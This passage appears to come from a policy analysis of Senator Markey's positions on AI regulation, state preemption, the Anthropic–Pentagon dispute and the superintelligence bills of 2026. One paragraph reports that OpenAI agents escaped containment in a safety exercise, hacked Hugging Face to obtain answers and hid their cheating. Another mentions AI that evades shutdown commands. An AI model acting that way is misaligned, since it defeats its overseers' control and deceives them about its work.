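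On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Markey's office credits an amendment he led with Cantwell and Blackburn. Blackburn probably mattered most, because she had negotiated the five-year version with Cruz and abandoned it shortly before the vote. The margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz himself voted to strike the provision once it was clearly going to lose, and by November Republican lawmakers were again circulating preemption language (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

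Supporters of the AI moratorium now wanted it in the annual defence bill, the NDAA. On 20 November, Markey and his fellow Massachusetts senator, Elizabeth Warren, wrote to their Democratic colleagues asking them to oppose the whole bill if it contained the moratorium. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, short of the 60 votes they needed to advance it. "Democrats have direct control over whether the AI moratorium is enacted into law," says the letter, reproduced in *Senators Markey, Warren Urge Democratic Colleagues to Stand Firm Against Big Tech* (2025), a release from Markey's office. The senators accused the industry of trying to "sneak" a provision into the bill at the last minute. Markey had tried to add his own launch ban to the annual defence bill in 2023, though openly and by amendment.

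According to the letter, states might no longer be able to protect children online, fight deepfakes, slow the rise in electricity prices, deal with the environmental effects of data centres, prevent algorithmic discrimination or keep workers safe. The letter does not mention catastrophic risk. Negotiators left the moratorium out of the final defence bill, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, from Senator Mike Moore's office.

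### From the executive order to December 2026

On 11 December 2025, President Trump acted without Congress and issued an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the broadband money. Markey's office called this "preempting state regulation" in *Senator Markey Statement on Trump AI Regulation Moratorium Executive Order* (2025), which overstates the order's power, because an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this point within days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order can still make such laws expensive to keep, through lawsuits and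 lost grants.

Six days later, Markey and ten colleagues introduced the States' Right to Regulate AI Act, which would bar the administration from implementing the order. He also filed it as an amendment to a package of spending bills (Senator Markey's office, *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation to Block Trump's Executive Order*, 2025). Senators Brian Schatz and Chris Murphy have a similar bill. On its own, Markey's bill would need either Trump's signature on a measure blocking his own order or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. The amendment had a better chance of becoming law because vetoing a spending bill risks shutting down parts of the government.

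On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state laws. Markey called the proposal "offensive" and urged Congress to pass his bill instead. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a draft policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC responded that the commission has no such power.

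Colorado's experience suggests that legal pressure can change a state's AI law without a court ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The suits were not the only cause, because the legislature had already delayed the act in 2025.

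By December 2026 Congress had not passed a preemption law. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June draft would have preempted state laws for three years, and one safety group objected that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill as introduced would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. It would not preempt state rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors or generally applicable laws.

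Most of the state powers that Markey defended in the 2025 letter would therefore survive the FRONTIER Act. The duties that states could no longer impose are the most useful against catastrophic risk, because they would make developers disclose what their models can do and what has gone wrong. A senator who defends state authority only as a remedy for present harms has fairly few grounds to oppose such a bill.

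On 19 November Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", under which state laws would remain in force if they were more protective than the federal one. This would suit Markey, whose AI Civil Rights Act also leaves other laws in force. The disputes would continue, because somebody would have to decide which of two differently designed laws protects people more.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft, under negotiation in the Senate, that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state laws. The draft is awkward for Markey because it contains the kind of binding national rule he asked for in June 2025 but would remove state powers he has defended ever since. Democrats will hold both chambers from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*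 (Smith, 2026), so a moratorium with no federal standard is now unlikely to pass, but a federal standard that displaces some state laws remains possible.

### One rule or fifty

Supporters of preemption have a serious argument: a developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, but states can make demands that no single product can meet. For example, one state could require chatbot companies to keep teenagers' conversations so that investigators could check for signs of self-harm, while another could require companies to delete them. Even if the laws differ only in strictness, a company may follow the strictest one everywhere, which would let one state's voters set the rule for the whole country. A large company can pay lawyers to track the different laws, but a start-up with six employees cannot, so differing state laws may protect the companies Markey most distrusts from competition.

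Competition with China also came up at the May 2025 hearing, where Cruz said that "China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030", as quoted in PBS's *OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman testifies on AI competition in Senate hearing*. Altman asked for "legal clarity", and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that "the fastest first mover" would probably win the contest for international influence. Smith gave the example of telecommunications, where Western companies invented the standards but Huawei, a subsidized Chinese company, then took much of the market. He was arguing about export policy, though, and his example does not show that state consumer laws slow American companies down.

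Markey replies to the patchwork argument that Congress can end the patchwork at any time by passing a national law. "We could legislate," he said in the June speech, but "I still see no appetite on the Republican side". This reply is strong against a ten-year ban, because the ban would have replaced fifty sets of state rules with none.

Markey's reply is weaker against a bill that contains a federal standard, and it does not address the cost to small companies. On China, he asserts the United States can have both safety and leadership, but does not say what he would give up if the two conflicted.

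Markey has accepted preemption before. The children's privacy law he championed in 1998 bars states from imposing liability inconsistent with it. In 2025, he objected to removing state laws before Congress had agreed on anything to replace them.

### Claims about donors

Markey often attributes preemption to the influence of wealthy donors. In December 2025 he said Trump's executive order delivered "exactly what his billionaire benefactors demanded". In March 2026 he said in a statement from Senator Markey's office (2026) that Trump was continuing to "repay Big Tech's campaign donations". Neither statement offers evidence that Trump acted in exchange for money.

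Some of what he alleges is on the public record. Technology companies lobbied for light regulation, and Meta, Amazon and Altman each gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration fund, which is separate from his campaign. Trump's Justice Department and a company owned by one of his largest campaign donors challenged the same law in Colorado. These facts show access and shared aims, but not that the donations caused the policy, which many Republicans favour anyway because they dislike regulation and fear losing to China. The administration has also been willing to hurt a leading AI company badly, as it showed with Anthropic in February 2026.

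### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

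Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events as described in the later court opinion. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a supply-chain risk, and three days later his department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

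Markey responded on the day of the deadline, when the Pentagon announced its intention. He called the label "reckless and unprecedented" and "an attempt to cripple an American firm for requesting legitimate safeguards", according to Senator Markey's office (2026). He asked Congress to reverse the decision. He and Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland also urged Hegseth to negotiate in good faith with all the department's AI contractors.

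The courts have since split. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order from Hegseth that barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation, Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed, as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain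 risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of defence work, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

Markey's charge that the government was trying to "destroy" Anthropic fits the sweeping orders Lin blocked better than the narrower designation that survived. The company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, but in September it was still preparing to sell shares to the public.

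Markey can consistently reject self-regulation and defend a company's self-imposed limits if the law is a minimum. He objects to self-regulation because nothing binds a company that chooses to do less, which does not imply that the government may punish a company for doing more. He similarly wants states to be free to go further than Washington.

Unlike a state legislature, Anthropic does not answer to voters. The Pentagon's best argument is that elected officials, acting within the law, should decide how the armed forces use a tool they have paid for, and that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful operation through its contract or its software. This argument should carry weight with anyone who objects to technology billionaires writing the rules, but Markey's statement did not answer it. He called for good-faith negotiations, which would have left a company and its customer to settle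 the limits on surveillance and weapons. His own argument is a reason to set those limits by statute, such as through the bans Senator Slotkin has proposed.

The dispute also complicates his claim about profit. Anthropic kept its two limits under threat of a large loss, which is hard to explain by greed alone, although a reputation for caution can also attract customers and staff. The limits were still fragile, but the pressure on them came from the government. Under the appeals court's ruling, a company that insists on such limits can lose the Pentagon's business to a rival that drops them.

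## Markey among Senate Democrats and the extinction warnings of September 2026

The Senate's first organised attempt to decide what an AI law should contain began in the autumn of 2023, while Markey's bills on catastrophic AI risks were in committee. Chuck Schumer of New York, then the majority leader, and a bipartisan working group held nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" with more than 150 people from industry, universities and civil society. Their roadmap, published on 15 May 2024, proposed $32 billion for AI research and development and left Senate committees to write the laws.

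Civil rights groups objected that the roadmap did little about discrimination. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected their responses. Spencer Overton, a law professor, found the word "bias" three times in its 30 pages, twice in an appendix. Cody Venzke of the ACLU complained that the roadmap only "acknowledges that some have concerns" about disparate impact, though tenant-screening software was already matching people to strangers' eviction records. The directors of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the forums "a stalling tactic". The Electronic Privacy Information Center found few meaningful proposals on safety either.

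Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law asked Congress to ban algorithmic discrimination and require testing before and after an algorithm goes into use. Four months later, Markey introduced the AI Civil Rights Act, which contained both measures and which Hewitt's group supports.

### The warnings and the Sanders bill

By the summer of 2026, many in Congress had a different worry. News came out in July that more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped containment during a safety exercise. The agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment and tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

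On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic after four months as a researcher, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several current employees backed him. Samuel Marks wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years" (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent (Reuters, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn*, 2026).

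Hubinger called his figure a personal view, and there are no past cases to check it against. Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic, which is good evidence that he was sincere but little evidence that he was right. The July break-in is firmer evidence because it showed that a leading developer could lose control of its own agents, although the damage was limited to a hack and nobody died.

Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Ted Lieu, Markey's House partner on the nuclear launch ban, promoted a bill requiring developers to build a "kill switch" that a person could activate. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a select committee on AI. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026) reported that outside Congress, Abdul El-Sayed,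 then running for the Senate in Michigan, backed a pause in development.

Not all Democrats shared the alarm. The senior Democrat on one committee, who asked Solender for anonymity, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The House had four working days left before the election, and Republican leaders showed no sign of hurry. President Trump said he was not worried.

On 3 September, five days before Coxon's post, Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who had cosponsored Markey's launch ban in 2023, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They unveiled the legislation itself on 23 September, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

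The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had created safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor the most capable systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as evading a shutdown command, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek agreements to stop other countries from building superintelligence.

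The bill's effect depends heavily on how it defines superintelligence, which usually means a system far better than humans at nearly everything. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary by Sanders and Casar, sets a lower bar. It includes any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A separate test covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. On the day the sponsors announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the permanent ban could apply to a product already on sale, and the temporary pause would matter much less than it seems to.

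Sanders's case for the bill resembles Markey's case against self-regulation. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office lists promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their models outgrew their safeguards, and argues that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep them. Markey had made a similar argument about technology companies and children.

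A search of news coverage found no statement by Markey on the extinction warnings, a pause or superintelligence, and the September announcement names only Sanders and Casar as sponsors. This is weak evidence about his views, because newspapers leave out much of what senators say and others may have signed the bill later. Markey and Gary Peters had already asked federal auditors about human extinction in a 2023 letter.

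### Five senators on the same questions

Sanders has the clearest position on a pause among the senators who responded. He wants an immediate pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Mark Kelly, the Arizona Democrat, wrote that "Washington needs to wake up and take this seriously", a statement that doesn't commit him to any particular remedy. Markey's published proposals all set conditions on how companies build AI, on the assumption that they will continue to build it.

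In September 2026, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, pointed on *The View* to legislation to regulate AI's "catastrophic risks". He went further than his rewriting of the state AI moratorium in 2025 had suggested he would. Markey's own agenda at the time did not use the language of catastrophe. A federal law on catastrophic risk is compatible with Cruz's wish to limit the states, because it could override their laws.

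Markey wants binding rules too, but the rules he has drafted for companies deal with bias, privacy, working conditions and energy. Maria Cantwell of Washington, his ally in the moratorium fight, is the Democrat who has drawn up rules for the most capable models. *Sen. Cantwell Unveils Six-Point Plan to Govern Frontier AI* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that her October 2026 plan would impose new safety, testing and disclosure rules. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, where Markey also sits, so he may have to vote on a similar proposal whether or not he writes a bill of his own.

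The senators divide differently over competition with China. In 2025, Cruz treated it as a reason to regulate lightly. Mark Warner of Virginia argued in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) that the country can strengthen AI safety without losing the race to China, and Markey has said much the same. Sanders rejects the idea that winning would help. He wrote in his newsletter post *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026) that a superintelligent AI that escapes control "will be humanity's problem".

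If nobody can control such a system, the country that builds it first gains nothing, so Sanders makes a good point about superintelligence. The point is less convincing as an argument for the pause, which would also stop work on models that people can control and that rivals would continue to improve. The pause would bind American companies at once, while other countries would have to be persuaded to join. Export controls could slow those countries in the meantime, but probably not stop them.

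Sanders and Markey both want to restrict AI data centres, but in different ways. Sanders introduced a bill to halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres nationwide until Congress passes an AI law that "ensures the safety and prosperity of the American people", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*. Markey's draft would let a company build if it obtained a federal certificate and paid for its effects on the grid. Kelly's 2025 plan, AI for America, is closer to Markey's, since it would have AI companies pay into a fund for energy infrastructure and retraining.

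The Sanders bill also puts present harms and catastrophic risk in one sentence. Construction could resume only after a law stopped companies from releasing products that threaten working families, "our privacy and civil rights, and the future of humanity", according to *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Sanders blames both the harms and the risk on ownership by a few very rich men who answer to nobody. Markey attacks the same men, usually over advertising, children or campaign donations.

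### Two objections to Markey's emphasis

People who take the September warnings seriously could say that Markey has the wrong priorities. Even a 1 per cent chance that AI kills all 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and no lawsuit or better statute could repair an extinction. On that reasoning, a senator with limited time should spend most of it on extinction risk and leave rental scores to others.

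This criticism fails if it means that Markey ignored catastrophe. Three years before Coxon's post, he had bills before the Senate on nuclear launch and biological weapons, and later events have made biological weapons look more urgent. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had stopped work by some scientists that might have led to biological weapons. That is roughly the danger Markey and Ted Budd wanted the health department to assess.

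The charge is much stronger on loss of control. None of Markey's bills would have required OpenAI to contain its agents, to detect the July break-in faster than it did (Sanders says it took nearly two weeks), or to tell anyone about it. Auditors under the AI Civil Rights Act would look for unequal effects on people, so a model could pass and still be able to break into another company's computers. If the risk is even a tenth of what Hubinger estimates, this is a serious gap.

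Markey's approach has some justification. The 80 million figure depends entirely on the 1 per cent estimate, which nobody knows how to measure, whereas the Massachusetts renter's refusal is documented. Laws on present harms may also be easier to pass. On 5 August 2026 the Commerce Committee, chaired by Cruz, unanimously approved Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, according to the Office of Sen. Edward Markey (2026). These points support the bills he has written, but they do not explain why he could not write one more, as Sanders and Cantwell did.

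In *The American Prospect*, a left-wing magazine, Wimbish and Dayen made nearly the opposite complaint. They argued that Coxon had set off "mass panic", the worst conditions for making sound policy, and asked why Democrats did not just use existing laws. They were also suspicious of the companies' motives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down and for the biggest firms to be free to coordinate, which the two writers thought could create a cartel. OpenAI and Anthropic were spending investors' money very fast, so a slowdown might suit them for reasons unrelated to safety.

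Markey is an odd target for the charge of panic, since he had complained in his July agenda that talk about AI was always about "what's next". He would presumably share the writers' dislike of an industry body that polices itself. But he disagrees with them about existing law, since nearly everything he proposes in the agenda is a new statute.

The Massachusetts renter's long wait for a settlement supports him. Existing law also needs someone willing to enforce it, and Trump's order on disparate-impact cases makes enforcement less likely. The writers' argument is stronger where an agency has a power it hasn't used, since a new statute would leave the same agency in charge.

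Existing law is an even weaker answer to the extinction warnings. Hacking is already a crime, and prosecutors can act against a company whose agents break into another firm's computers, though only after the break-in. That may be good enough for burglary, but anyone who believes even a small part of what Coxon wrote will want rules that apply before a model is built or released.

### The 2026 election and the December keynote

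Markey won the Democratic primary on 1 September 2026, beating Representative Seth Moulton by 64.9 per cent to 35.1 with about 96 per cent of ballots counted (Lee, *80-Year-Old Sen. Ed Markey Holds Off Younger Challenger in Democratic Primary*, 2026). Moulton was 47, and many treated the race as a contest between generations. On 3 November Markey won another six-year term, defeating the Republican John Deaton, a lawyer and former Marine (WAMC, *Massachusetts U.S. Sen. Markey declared winner in reelection bid*, 2026).

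On 1 December Markey gave a keynote at the National Press Club in Washington, at a conference on broadband and AI. Saxena (2026), in *Author of the 1996 Telecom Act, Sen. Markey Now Has a 6-Part Agenda*, reports that he compared AI with the arrival of fast internet connections. "In 1996 only birds tweeted and TikTok was the sound of a clock," he said. He said the question for Congress was whether the new revolution would "benefit everyone or just the companies that stand to profit". He asked for protections for children, workers, patients and people who live near data centres.

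He also called the midterms a referendum on AI and the data centres that power it, and warned that voters would stay unsatisfied if their representatives came back in two years without results. To support the first claim, he would need exit polls showing that AI changed votes, or at least that many people named it as a main reason for their choice. The poll on the pace of AI in his agenda shows neither, because people can dislike that pace and still vote on other issues, such as grocery prices.

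The themes Democrats emphasised suggest otherwise. The day after the election, the law firm Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate* listed four themes shared by the party's leaders in both chambers: oversight, costs, health care and the war with Iran. AI was not among them. Markey's own result doesn't help his case either. *Healey, Markey Cruise to Reelection in Massachusetts Midterms* (Ruiz-Macias, 2026) reports that he won 63 per cent, while Governor Maura Healey, who was on the same ballot and had no comparable AI platform, won 62. Both results seem to reflect the state's Democratic leaning and a good year for the party.

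Still, a weaker version of the claim is probably true. Data centres raise electricity bills, which makes them part of the argument about costs. Speaker Mike Johnson planned to spend some of the House's last days before the election on a bill to regulate data centres, which he would probably not have done if Republicans thought nobody cared. By 4 December the Democrats, who were about to take over Congress, were arguing that the growth of AI required action, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026).

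Markey will have a say in that action but will not lead it. On the day of his keynote, Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader, and Markey revealed that he had voted for Chris Van Hollen of Maryland (Reilly, Jalonick and Cappelletti, 2026, *Schumer reelected Democratic leader; Markey reveals he voted for rival Van Hollen*). Sanders and Warner are both on Schumer's new leadership team. Markey evidently is not, because *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team* (Stanton, 2026) identifies Sanders as the only member of the team who has publicly said he voted against Schumer.

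Markey has been the top Democrat on the Small Business Committee since January 2025, according to his office's *Senator Markey to Lead as Top Democrat on Small Business and Entrepreneurship* (2025). Seniority usually decides who becomes chair, so he is in line to run the committee from January 2027, though he could move elsewhere. The committee has little direct power over AI companies, but it would bring him into regular contact with the small landlords and start-ups that would have to check their algorithms under his AI Civil Rights Act.

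Whether Markey ends up empty-handed, the outcome he warned about, depends largely on Trump, who will still be able to veto whatever a Democratic Congress passes. The Youth AI Privacy Act, which every Republican on the Commerce Committee supports, looks like the best prospect. Unless both chambers pass it in the last weeks of 2026, it will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and Markey will have to reintroduce it.
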